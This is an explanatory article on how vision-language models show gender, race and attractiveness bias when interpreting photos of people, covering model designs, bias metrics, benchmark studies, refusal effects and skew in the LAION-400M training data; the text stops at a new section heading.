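# Bias in vision-language models that interpret images of people, and its detection by comparing models

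## What does a vision-language model do with a photograph of a person, and what counts as bias?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image, usually with some text, and returns either text or a score of how well a text fits the image. Such models describe pictures for blind users, search photo collections and answer questions in chatbots. Many of those pictures show people, and the models' answers can differ with a person's gender, race, age or facial features when those traits should make no difference. Researchers call this bias. A common way to look for it is to give several models the same images and questions and compare their answers, a method called cross-model comparison. How reliable this method is depends on what the models do with a photograph and which of their answers count as biased.

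### Two routes from photograph to answer

In a hypothetical photograph, a woman in blue scrubs stands in a hospital corridor, with no name badge or anything else in view to show what her job is.

A contrastive model, one of the two main designs, writes nothing about her. It scores captions that somebody else has supplied. The best-known example is CLIP, from Radford, Kim and colleagues' *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder, which turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which does the same for each caption. A user types in the candidates, say "A photo of a doctor" and "A photo of a nurse". The program computes the cosine similarity $s_k$ between the photograph's numbers and those of caption $k$ (it is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction) and converts the similarities into probabilities:

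$$p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha s_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha s_j}}$$

Training sets the scale $\alpha$, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. At that cap, a small difference in similarity produces a large difference in probability. For example, similarities of 0.25 for "nurse" and 0.23 for "doctor" become probabilities of 88% and 12%.

The probabilities add up to one over whatever captions are on the list. If there are only two captions and neither is "physiotherapist", the program can't correctly label a physiotherapist in scrubs, but it still gives one of the captions a high probability. Radford and colleagues showed how much the list matters when they ran CLIP on 10,000 face photographs. They gave it labels for race and gender, plus three crime-related labels such as "thief" and four non-human ones such as "animal". CLIP assigned a crime-related or non-human label to 35.0% of the images of children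 aged 3 to 9. When the researchers added the label "child", that fell to 4.3%, with the same model and the same faces. A contrastive model can also start from a caption and rank images by how well they fit it. The audit in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) does this with healthcare job titles and face photographs.

A generative model, the design behind current chatbots, writes its own text and doesn't need candidate captions. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical one. A vision encoder cuts the photograph into small square patches and computes numbers for each. A small connecting network then compresses the numbers for every two-by-two block of patches into one "visual token", a list of numbers in the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the visual tokens and the user's question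 and produces the answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on those inputs and the words already written. For the corridor photograph, it might write "a nurse", "a healthcare worker" or, on request, a page about the woman's childhood.

Many generative models use the image half of a contrastive model as their vision encoder. Qwen3-VL, for example, starts from SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style encoder. In *Mapping Bias in Vision Language Models*, Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP and three LLaVA models, which are open generative systems that contain a CLIP encoder. On one set of portraits, the LLaVA models scored about 30 points higher than CLIP at labelling race, so the encoder alone does not determine a model's answer.

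Most vision-language models still use a pretrained encoder, as Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, but Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and other models feed the patches straight into the language model without an encoder. When Brown and colleagues built comparable versions of each, the jointly trained encoder did as well as the pretrained one, while the encoder-free version did worse at answering questions about images. According to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the models in that family have a separate vision encoder, except for a "unified" 12-billion-parameter model.

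### The order of training

In *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026) summarize the usual training of a generative model as four steps. First, the vision encoder learns, typically from image-text pairs, mostly web pictures with whatever caption or description accompanied them. CLIP learned from 400 million such pairs, and SigLIP 2 from 40 billion samples. Training ends here for a purely contrastive model. In a generative model, the connecting network then learns to fit the encoder's output to an existing language model, usually while the encoder and language model stay frozen. Next, all the parts train together on instruction data, which consist of images with a request and a suitable answer. The last step is reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others.

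Post-training is the training after the main run that teaches a model to follow instructions and decline some requests. Developers define it differently, so two models described in the same words may have had quite different training. The Qwen Team first trained only the connecting network on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material, then trained the whole model on roughly two trillion more. Its post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, imitation of stronger models and reinforcement learning. ZAYA1-VL-8B was released without reinforcement learning.

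### Facts, identity labels and guesses

When asked about the woman in the corridor, a generative model can give a reply that mixes three kinds of statement. One kind describes visible facts, such as her blue scrubs, which anyone can check against the picture.

Others are identity labels, such as "woman" or "Asian", which look like visible facts but are less certain. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) list gender among the properties that appearance cannot determine, because a picture shows how someone presents and not how they identify. CLIP's accuracy on gender was above 95% for every racial group that Radford and colleagues tested, but the dataset had only two gender labels, and a model can score highly on such labels and still be wrong about everyone they leave out.

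The third kind is the unwarranted inference, a claim that the image gives no evidence for, such as that she is competent, that she is honest, or that she earns $80,000 a year. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, a safety document for an early image-reading version of GPT-4, uses the term "ungrounded inferences" for much the same thing. OpenAI had outside testers check the model for assumptions about people and places that neither the image nor the user's text supported.

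Her occupation falls between these. Her scrubs are visible and make "doctor" or "nurse" far more likely than "pilot", but they do not show whether she is a doctor or a nurse. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) accept two responses to this sort of picture. The first is to decline to choose, or to choose at random. The second is to choose based on some other cue, such as an expensive suit, provided the model gives the same answers for a man and a woman, and for a Black person and a white person, in the same scene.

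Gender can help a model guess a person's job. Fraser and Kiritchenko took their pairs of male- and female-dominated jobs from US labour statistics, so on typical photographs a model that follows the stereotype would be right more often than a coin flip. But its mistakes would be concentrated on women who are doctors and men who are nurses, instead of being spread over everybody. Calling this pattern bias is a judgment about fairness, and better average accuracy does not refute it.

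### Three forms of bias

The plainest form of bias is an unequal error rate. In the CLIP test on faces, the model wrongly gave a non-human label to about 14% of the photographs of Black people, and to fewer than 8% of the photographs of each other racial group. A group gap is the difference between two groups in how often a model makes an error or gives a certain answer.

Stereotyped description is harder to pin down because it need not contain any error. When Radford and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress, it applied labels about hair, such as "blonde", significantly more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. Such labels can be accurate, but the model tends to pick out different traits for women and men. The same pattern is more vivid in the backstories that Fraser and Kiritchenko asked LLaVA to write for pictures of runners. The Black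 man became Zavier, from a low-income neighbourhood with few opportunities, and the white woman became Sophia, the privately educated daughter of successful businesspeople. The two runners differ in both race and gender, so the example illustrates the pattern without isolating a cause. Fraser and Kiritchenko are also unsure what an ideal story would be, since a model that never mentioned race would leave out discrimination that real people face.

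Bias can also take the form of unwarranted inferences that vary with a person's appearance. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, took 48 photographs of people at work and used an image editor to make ten versions of each, changing only the race and gender of the face. Clothes, pose and background stayed the same. Sets like this are called matched images. When asked to pick a salary bracket, four models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-VL-Plus) placed the male versions higher on average. A fifth, DeepSeek-VL2, repeated the same options too often to give a usable average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may have slightly changed perceived age or expression, but their checks suggest that such artefacts do not account for the results.

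A model can also make the same unwarranted inference about everyone. If it guessed $100,000 for every face, every guess would be unfounded, but there would be no gap between groups.

The results also depend on how the question is put. Chen and colleagues found that models tended to favour men when asked who earns more and women when asked who seems safer to approach. Fraser and Kiritchenko found no significant racial difference when four models had to choose between a criminal and an innocent reading of a scene. But when the models wrote freely about a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four associated the Black man with crime and none associated the white woman with it.

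### What harm the answers do

Katzman and colleagues build on a distinction between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when members of a social group unfairly lose access to opportunities or resources, such as a job or a loan. Representational harm comes from how a model's output portrays a group, which shapes what people believe about the group and so affects its standing in society.

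Their taxonomy of representational harms comes from image tagging, which attaches descriptive words to pictures. Stereotyping is closest to the corridor photograph, and their example is a system that tags female doctors "nurse". Demeaning a group means portraying its members as less worthy of respect, as when Google Photos tagged an image of Black people "gorillas". A system erases a group when it fails to recognize its members or what belongs to them, for instance by not applying the tag "person" to someone in a hijab. Reifying is more abstract, as when a classifier with two gender outputs reinforces the belief that gender is visible and comes in exactly two kinds, even if no particular output offends anyone.

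Katzman and colleagues treat denying people the ability to identify themselves as a harm to individuals that can contribute to the other four types. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) counts it as a fifth type. The remedies can conflict, since removing all identity tags avoids reifying groups but risks erasing them. Katzman and colleagues suggest that the right choice may differ between a social media platform and a tool for blind users.

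They also thought computer vision systems less prone to allocational harm, because such systems do not typically hand out jobs or money. That is less reassuring now that vision-language models are used for judgments that inform hiring and screening, as Chen and colleagues point out. Their salary test imitates such a judgment. They gave each model a job title, a short biography and one of the edited portraits, and asked for a salary in dollars. Changing only the face could change the salary. The racial gaps were widest for chief executives, where some models recommended much lower salaries for non-White faces, and they shrank or reversed in other jobs. The test did not affect anyone's pay, but an employer who used these salaries would pay people differently because of how a model portrayed them.

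### Three captions for one photograph

Suppose three models caption the corridor photograph. Models A and B return "a nurse in a hospital corridor", and model C returns "a doctor in a hospital corridor". Assuming the woman is not both, at least one caption is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. If she is a nurse, C is wrong; if she is a doctor, A and B are wrong; and if she is a physiotherapist, all three are wrong. The two-to-one majority doesn't settle the question, because the photograph contains nothing about her job that A and B could have detected and C missed. Settling it requires an external reference, which is a standard of correctness from outside the compared models, such as the woman's own statement.

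If C also returns "nurse" and the woman is a doctor, all three captions are wrong, but the comparison flags nothing because they match. How often this false agreement happens depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated.

One wrong caption is only an error, so to find a bias, a tester would add matched images of men in the same corridor and see whether the answers change. If only A switches from "nurse" to "doctor" for the men, A has a model-specific bias, one that the compared models lack. If all three models switch, the bias is shared. A tester who looks only at the differences between models could miss a shared bias. For example, if the three models use "nurse" for women 30, 32 and 35 percentage points more often than for men, they differ from each other by at most 5 points, even though each has a gap of at least 30 points.

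Fraser and Kiritchenko found a real example in four open models from 2023, which all tended to label men in scrubs as doctors and women in scrubs as nurses. The numbers for that one scene are small, but across 20 ambiguous job scenes the difference between men and women was statistically significant for every model. Chen and colleagues found both shared and differing biases. All four models with usable averages guessed higher salaries for men, but on education GPT-5 and Llama favoured women while Qwen favoured men. Comparing the models would immediately reveal the disagreement on education.

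Some biases fit neither category. Three of the four models Fraser and Kiritchenko tested tended to give white people higher social status than Black people in the same scene, and the difference was significant in two. Across all four models, this bias is common but not shared. A comparison of only those three would count it as shared, based on the same answers.

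## How is bias in a model's answers about people measured?

To compare models for bias, testers first turn each model's answers into a number. They gather pictures of people from two or more groups, give the model the same request with every picture and count how often it gives a certain answer for each group. The main difficulties are the pictures, the wording of the request and the cases where the model declines to answer, because each can create a difference between groups or hide one.

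### From counts to a score

The simplest score is the group gap, $p_A - p_B$, where $p_A$ is the share of pictures of group A that get a certain answer and $p_B$ is the share for group B. If a model labels 12% of the faces in one group "criminal" and 8% in another, the gap is 4 percentage points.

Max Skew is the largest relative difference between two groups. An audit of CLIP and its open counterpart OpenCLIP uses it, and so does *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias* (2025), a study of multilingual contrastive models. The calculation divides the difference by each group's figure in turn and keeps the larger result:

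$$\text{Skew}(A,B) = \max\left(\frac{|p_A - p_B|}{p_B},\ \frac{|p_B - p_A|}{p_A}\right)$$

In the example, 4 divided by 8 is 0.50 and 4 divided by 12 is 0.33. Max Skew is therefore 0.50, which means the first group gets the label 50% more often than the second.

That figure could be very misleading on its own. Rates of 0.12% and 0.08% also give 0.50, though the model then insults a hundredth as many people. A model that calls 30% of both groups criminals scores zero. The score can also get worse while the model improves. If a developer cuts the rates from 12% and 8% to 3% and 1%, the gap halves and most of the false accusations disappear, but Max Skew rises from 0.50 to 2.00. Max Skew therefore has to be reported with the rate of harmful answers. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias* records the share of all portraits whose top label is "criminal", "animal" or the negative end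 of a pair of traits. In the example, that rate falls from 10% to 2% if the groups are of equal size.

With more than two groups, the skew can be averaged over all pairs or reported for the pair with the largest relative difference. The same study uses the average and describes it as an upper bound on the bias of any one pair, but the skew of the worst pair can be higher than the average. In the face test by Radford and colleagues, the share of images that CLIP put in crime-related categories ranged from 1.3% to 24.9% across seven racial groups. The average skew over the 21 possible pairs is about 4.5, while the skew between the two extreme groups is about 18.

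In the multilingual study, $p$ is a group's average cosine similarity to a caption, not the share of pictures that get a label, so its Max Skew values are not comparable with those computed from label rates. Suppose that the "criminal" caption has a similarity of 0.25 with faces in one group and 0.23 with faces in the other, and that the only other caption has a similarity of 0.24 with faces in both groups. The Max Skew of the similarities is 0.09. At CLIP's maximum scale of 100, however, the probabilities of the "criminal" label are 73% and 27%, and their Max Skew is 1.7.

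A third measure with almost the same name, MaxSkew@k, applies to image search. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses it to study CLIP. For each group, it divides the group's share of the top $k$ results by the share the group ought to have, then takes the logarithm. The score is the highest of these values. If women should make up half of the top 100 pictures for "nurse" but make up 70 of them, the score is $\ln(0.7/0.5)$, or 0.34.

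### Direct questions about one person

The most obvious test is to show a model one photograph and ask a closed question about the person, such as which income bracket she falls into. VisBias, a benchmark from 2025, includes multiple-choice questions of this sort. *VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes VisBias as 700 selected real photographs, each showing one person, that cover combinations of race, gender and occupation. VisBias also has indirect tasks, such as describing a picture or completing a form. A model may be less careful about a judgment when it is one of many fields on a form than when asked for it directly.

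The measured bias depends heavily on which answers the tester allows. In *DeepBias*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow "yes", "no" and "cannot determine". In one item, they show the model generated pictures of an Asian, a white and a Latino person. With each picture, they tell the model that police stopped this person outside a supermarket and ask whether he committed a crime. The picture contains no evidence either way, so Li and colleagues count both "yes" and "no" as bias.

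This is a strict test of whether a model makes unwarranted inferences, but it doesn't measure differences between groups. A model that answered "no" for every face would have a bias rate of 100% despite treating all groups the same. To find unequal treatment, a tester would have to break the results down by group and count "yes" and "no" answers separately.

### Two people in one picture

A comparison test shows the model two people and makes it choose between them. To build one, Raj and colleagues gave the image generator FLUX short prompts that name an identity and an activity, such as a woman programming. They then joined the resulting pictures side by side in pairs, which produced more than 30 million combined images. These cover 75 activities and eight kinds of identity, including age, religion, nationality and physical traits.

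There are four types of questions. The first asks what each person is doing, to check whether the model can see what is happening. The second asks who is better at the activity, or who is struggling with it. The third is based on a psychological theory of stereotypes, and uses plain portraits to ask which of two people is, for example, honest or incompetent. The fourth asks for a decision, such as whom to hire as a cook when both people are cooking. The main score is selection frequency, which is how often the model picks a person, as a percentage of the times that person is an option.

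Raj and colleagues tested three open models, LLaVA-1.6, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-VL2, which have between 4.5 and 11 billion parameters. The models often picked old and disabled people as the ones who were struggling. They were more likely to identify Vietnamese, Indian and Native American people as struggling when they appeared beside somebody Western, but the reverse did not hold. Answers to one type of question did not predict answers to another. The models treated German and Greek people as capable but seldom chose them for a role, while they stereotyped Black, Moroccan and Nepali people heavily but chose them often. A test of hiring decisions alone would have made the models appear to favour the people they stereotyped.

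When a model is forced to choose between two people, selecting one means rejecting the other, so the average selection rate over everybody is 50% whatever the model prefers. In the VIGNETTE results, all three models average roughly 40–50% for hiring decisions but favour different people. Similar averages are therefore very weak evidence of similar biases. A forced choice can also exaggerate a slight preference. If a model judges two cooks almost equally suitable but picks the same one every time, their selection rates can be far apart.

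The answer options also name the identities, so a model choosing between "Muslim" and "Christian" could be reacting to the words rather than the faces. Raj and colleagues repeated part of the test with "the left person" and "the right person" as the options. Many selection rates barely moved, but several changed a lot or reversed. Some of this may come from models confusing left and right, a known weakness. Even so, where the rates changed this much, the results cannot count as reactions to the picture alone.

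Raj and colleagues have since tested newer models, though only on 100 image pairs of people cooking. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, and the open model Qwen3-VL-30B. All four had uneven selection rates, with low rates for Chinese and Russian people. The rates for other identities, including professors, maids and Argentinians, differed between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The 100 pairs show only 200 people spread over many identities, so the rate for any one identity is based on very few pictures. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that newer models still select people unevenly, but poor evidence about which identities they favour.

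### Stories about a face

Closed questions can only reveal biases that the tester thought to ask about. In *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) let the models write freely instead. They used 40 photographs from a standardized set with the same lighting, background, pose and neutral expression, showing ten Black men, ten Black women, ten white men and ten white women. GPT-4 Turbo, BLIP-3, Ovis1.6 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 50 very short stories about each person's typical day, for a total of 2,000 stories per model.

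Lee and colleagues then looked for the familiar kind of stereotype, in which certain topics turn up more for one group, and for uniformity, which is how much the stories about a group resemble each other. To measure uniformity, they used a language model to turn each story into a list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of stories. If the stories about women are more similar to each other than the stories about men are, the model that wrote them is portraying women as more alike.

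All four models wrote more uniform stories about women than about men. The effect was consistent but not huge, at least 0.19 on a standardized scale. In a separate survey, 415 people rated how male or female, and how Black or white, the faces looked. In all four models, the stories were more uniform for faces that looked more typical of their gender.

No single gender difference in topics appeared in all four models, and some of the differences in individual models ran against stereotype. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, wrote about basketball more for women than for men. A tester who counted only topics would have missed the gender bias that the uniformity measure finds in every model using the same stories.

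The results for race partly contradicted what Lee and colleagues expected. Three models wrote more uniform stories about white Americans than about Black Americans, and Ovis1.6 showed no significant difference. But every model mentioned basketball more in stories about Black Americans. Although the stereotype seems flattering, Lee and colleagues point out that it can reduce people to their group.

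Although the models wrote many stories, the gender result rests on only 20 women and 20 men. The models are also old by now. A later study by Hirota and colleagues, discussed below, tested story writing in models up to GPT-5, but it counted the characters' jobs and traits and did not repeat the uniformity test.

### The same person with one change

The tests so far compare different people, who may differ in more than their group. Matched images remove most of this problem, because if the answers change after an edit to one attribute, the edit must be responsible. Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues used this method to study attractiveness in *Beauty and the Bias*. They ran photographs of 462 people, in identical clothes and with neutral expressions, through the beauty filter of a popular selfie app, for a total of 924 images including the originals. Human raters had found 96.1% of the people more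 attractive after the filter and nobody less attractive.

Seven open models (Gemma 3, Phi 3.5, DeepSeek, Molmo, Qwen2, Pixtral and LLaVA 1.5) answered 91 two-way questions about each image. Of these questions, 39 concerned jobs, 41 concerned traits such as confident or insecure, and 11 concerned conditions such as wealth. Models can favour whichever option comes first, so each question appeared in four arrangements. Each arrangement ran three times, giving 12 answers per question for each image. The image's score on that question, from 0 to 1, was the share of those answers that matched the stereotype. In total, the models answered about seven million prompts.

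The filter made a statistically significant difference in 83.8% of the choices, averaged over the models. (The abstract gives 86.2%, which doesn't match the figures for the individual models.) At the significance threshold that Gulati and colleagues used, chance alone would produce only about one significant result in 91. For choices between a good and a bad trait, the share was 92.6%, and the filtered face nearly always got the good trait. Psychologists call the same tendency in humans the attractiveness halo effect. In all seven models, the filter had a larger effect for pictures of women than for pictures of men.

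These percentages show how many results were statistically significant, but not how large the differences were. With hundreds of faces on each side, even a small shift can be significant, so "83.8% of scenarios" does not mean that the filter changed 83.8% of answers. The statistical test also treats the original and filtered photographs as unrelated sets of people. Comparing each person with their own filtered version would have made fuller use of the matched pairs.

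The filter may also have changed more than attractiveness. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge earlier research finding that beauty filters make people look younger and make faces of different races look more alike. Some of the "attractiveness" effect could therefore be an effect of apparent age. The face swaps of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, raise the same concern, because the editing tool may change traits other than the intended one.

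The study also reports gender and race differences, but those comparisons are between different people who were not matched, so other differences between them could affect the results. The models gave significantly different answers for men and women in 93.2% of the choices between gender-stereotyped jobs, and every significant difference followed the stereotype.

All seven models are open and have at most 13 billion parameters. The photographs' licences forbid sending the images to models that run on a company's servers. The best evidence from matched faces and newer models is the salary test by Chen and colleagues, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but varied race and gender, not attractiveness.

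### What else can produce a gap

When the images are not matched, the scene is the most common confounder. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, give the example of kitchen utensils, which appear more often in pictures of women. A model that mentions cooking more for women may simply be describing the utensils. VIGNETTE controls the activity but deliberately lets background, lighting and clothing vary, on the grounds that real people appear in typical surroundings. This makes the pictures more natural, but it also makes the cause of any difference harder to identify.

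Synthetic faces allow much tighter control, but the image generator has biases of its own. The evidence suggests these biases usually have little effect on the results. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared CLIP's responses to controlled synthetic faces and to two collections of real photographs. The overall statistics were similar, and the synthetic set differed clearly on only one measure, and only for white people. Raj and colleagues ran a similar check with real photographs of people cooking or programming. Selection rates mostly matched those for synthetic pictures, with a few large exceptions, including GPT-5.2 on programming. They also tested 100 pairs from a second image generator and found broadly the same pattern.

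VIGNETTE's identity labels are a deeper problem than its generated images. They include "mafia", "thug", "Satanist" and "clown", which an image generator can only show through costumes. The models rated mafia members as trustworthy and Christians as untrustworthy, but this is hard to relate to how models treat real people, since no actual group looks like the generator's mafia members. Even for nationality and religion, the human checkers recognized most identities by clothes, objects and facial features, so the scores for "Sikhs" partly reflect how the models respond to turbans.

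The other studies use more ordinary but crude categories. Each uses two genders, and the story test uses two races. Lee and colleagues partly address this with typicality ratings, which measure variation within a group. With these ratings, they found an effect that doesn't show up in an average for "women".

Wording matters in every design. Raj and colleagues tried two paraphrases of each core question with Llama 3.2 and found full agreement more than 60% of the time on average, which they consider robust. Still, a sizeable minority of answers were not fully stable when only the phrasing changed, which is a lot if the bias itself amounts to a few percentage points. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, conclude that tests based on questions about images need several wordings of each question. Lee and colleagues used only one, because small changes in their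 prompt often led models to refuse.

Free-text answers have to be graded, which adds another source of error. *Bias in the Picture* (2025), a benchmark of news photographs, uses a language model to grade answers and has humans check the grades. Hirota and colleagues also used a language model, Qwen3-32B, and found that it agreed with human annotators about 97% of the time. The remaining errors do little harm if they fall evenly across groups, but a grader that tends to label an ambiguous hospital job "doctor" in a story about a man and "nurse" in a story about a woman will create a false gap or widen a real one.

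To guard against this, Hirota and colleagues gave the grader no information about the person in the photograph. This helps, but a story can still reveal its main character's gender, which may match the person's. A grader can also be related to the models it grades, as Qwen3-32B is to three of the models in that study. Hirota and colleagues also tried other graders and report that the results still held.

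### When the model declines to answer

Many current models refuse to guess things about people in photographs. This is often the right response, but it can hide bias. Suppose a tester asks "doctor or nurse?" about 100 men and 100 women in scrubs, and the model refuses 90 times in each group. It calls seven of the remaining ten men doctors, and three of the remaining ten women. Counting only the answers, the rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 18% of the time, so the tester cannot claim to have found a bias. If the tester instead counts refusals as ordinary answers that are not "doctor", the same responses give rates of 7% and 3%, a gap of only 4 points.

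Bias is even harder to measure when a model refuses to answer more often for one group than for another. If a model declined mostly when the picture showed a woman, the refusals would themselves be unequal treatment, and the remaining answers about women and men would no longer be comparable.

Hirota and colleagues measured how common refusals are. They took 300 prompts from each of four existing benchmarks: SB-Bench, ModSCAN and VLA-gender, which are recent tests for stereotypes, and PAIRS, the set of parallel pictures by Fraser and Kiritchenko. They checked the answers by hand and counted any output that could not be used to compare groups as a refusal. The table gives the percentage of refusals.

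| Model | SB-Bench | ModSCAN | VLA-gender | PAIRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 98 | 98 | 81 |
| GPT-5 | 83 | 49 | 97 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90 | 94 | 90 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80 | 61 | 86 | 41 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 80 | 63 | 71 | 61 |

Three of these models are open, so the problem is not limited to commercial chatbots. Refusal also depends on the request. GPT-5 refused about half of the PAIRS prompts but guessed salaries when Chen and colleagues asked it to.

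Researchers handle refusals in incompatible ways. Gulati and colleagues offered no neutral option, and Raj and colleagues used software that restricted their three main models to the listed answers. Lee and colleagues tried more than 50 prompts before finding one that all four models would follow, which may have led them to choose the least sensitive wording. Li and colleagues count "cannot determine" as the correct answer, so a model that always chose it would score perfectly but provide almost no usable data for comparing answers between groups.

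Li and colleagues, however, do not treat one safe answer as conclusive. Their system asks follow-up questions over several turns, rewriting the question based on the previous reply, because a model that declines a blunt question may still make the same judgment when asked about a more specific situation. The system also learns to generate more questions of the kind that produced biased answers. This makes it good at finding questions that elicit bias, but it also means that its failure rates cannot estimate how often ordinary users would get a biased answer.

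Hirota and colleagues avoid refusals by not asking about the person in the image. The user attaches a face photograph with a note that it is their own, then asks the model to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a university-level term, or answer an exam question. An unbiased model may ignore the photograph or give the story's hero the user's gender, but the hero's job, the difficulty of the explanation and the accuracy of the exam answers should not depend on the user's race or gender. On a sample of 300 prompts, none of the five models in the table refused.

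They applied the test to 20 models, 16 open and four closed (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7). Bias scores range from 0 to 100, and stories produced by far the highest. Characters were more often mechanics for male users and nurses for female users, and more often health workers for Black users and lawyers for white users. On this task, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race, while InternVL3.5-14B had the worst gender score, 48.0. The closed models did better on average (19.0 against 29.3 for the open models, with gender and race combined), though GPT-4o had a worse gender score than several open models.

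Small differences between these scores mean little. The measure cannot fall below zero, so chance pushes it upwards. Even if a model is fair, a job that appears in only five or six of the stories will rarely be spread evenly over the groups. A model's score on one task also poorly predicted its score on another (correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.21), so ranking models by bias in their stories would give quite a different order from ranking them by bias in their physics explanations.

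The method's main limitation is that it measures how a model treats a user whose face it has seen, rather than how it describes other people in images. That treatment is important for chatbots, but a model could do well on this measure and still caption a photo of a stranger in scrubs "nurse" because she is a woman.

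## How do the training data put bias into a model?

If a word accompanies pictures of one group more often than pictures of another, a contrastive model can come to associate the word with the first group. This can happen even though nobody gives the model a list of stereotypes or labels the people in its training pictures by gender or race.

### From co-occurrence to association

In each training step, the model receives a batch of $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions. It computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between every picture $i$ and every caption $j$. Training then adjusts both encoders to reduce the contrastive loss:

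$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to a picture's own caption out of all the captions in the batch, calculated like the probabilities for "doctor" and "nurse" in the corridor example. The second is the probability it gives to a caption's own picture. The loss falls as these probabilities rise.

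Any association that helps the model match pictures with captions reduces the loss, even if it is a stereotype. If most pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, the model can match those pictures and captions better by moving "nurse" closer to pictures of women. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) point out in *Data Matters Most* that the training signal depends only on what occurs together in a batch, so the most common pairings dominate.

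For an ideal model with unlimited capacity and very large batches, the loss is lowest when, up to a constant,

$$\alpha\, s(\text{picture}, \text{caption}) = \log\frac{P(\text{picture}, \text{caption})}{P(\text{picture})\,P(\text{caption})}$$

The right-hand side measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Suppose women are 45% of the people in the training pictures but 80% of those in pictures captioned "nurse". For two pictures that differ only in gender, the right-hand side is ln(0.80/0.45), or 0.58, for the woman and ln(0.20/0.55), or −1.01, for the man. These values differ by 1.59, which at CLIP's maximum scale of 100 is a difference in similarity of only 0.016. If the model then chooses between "nurse" and a caption with no gender skew, the odds of "nurse" are 4.9 times as high for the woman as for the man.

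When a group is under-represented, the model has fewer examples of it to learn from, so it may recognize the group's members less reliably, and a small number of captions can have a large influence on what it associates with them. But a shortage of women does not by itself tie "nurse" to either gender, because the formula divides by how common each picture and caption is. Skewed captions are a separate problem, which can exist even when every group is equally common. Filtering, in which developers discard pairs they consider poor, can make both problems worse.

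### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Measuring how skewed a real dataset is requires knowing who is in the pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels the people in the whole of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images with their alt text, the description that a website attaches to an image. About 376 million of the image-text pairs were still available when the researchers downloaded the dataset in 2022.

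The object detector YOLO11 drew 276,824,258 boxes around people, though an appendix gives the total as about 267 million. One person checked 200 images and found that the boxes were correct in 82.5% of them, that 10% had a box around something other than a person, and that the detector had missed somebody in 7.5%. Girrbach and colleagues then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels don't reliably match human ones below that size. About 200 million boxes remained, in 107.5 million images.

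To label gender, three vision-language models (InternVL3-2B, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6-7B) sorted three million of the boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". The researchers selected 100,000 boxes on which all three models agreed, except in the rare "mixed" category, where they added a fourth model and sometimes accepted two votes out of three. They trained a classifier on most of these boxes and used it to label the rest of the dataset. The classifier matched 97.2% of the labels in a held-out portion, but those labels also came from the models. It scored 95% and 90% on two collections with human labels, which are more informative tests.

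Race was harder to label. Girrbach and colleagues used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. They searched the alt text for related countries and terms, took a million boxes per category, and kept a box only if all three models chose the category that the search term suggested. They kept 33.5% of the "Black" boxes but only 2.7% of the "Latino" ones. The resulting classifier matched about 87% of held-out labels.

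Two people also labelled 648 images by hand. For race, their agreement with the classifier was 0.638 on Cohen's κ, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.654, so the classifier's score reflects the difficulty of applying the racial categories as much as the classifier's own errors. For gender, the classifier never confused male with female in this check, but it sometimes relied on clothing to assign a gender to someone who was mostly hidden.

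By these labels, 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. White people account for about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label, and the classifier put White people in that category more often than others, so the true share of White people is probably higher. Only 17% of the images show both men and women. In most of the other images of people, the caption's words are paired with only one gender.

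### What the captions say about whom

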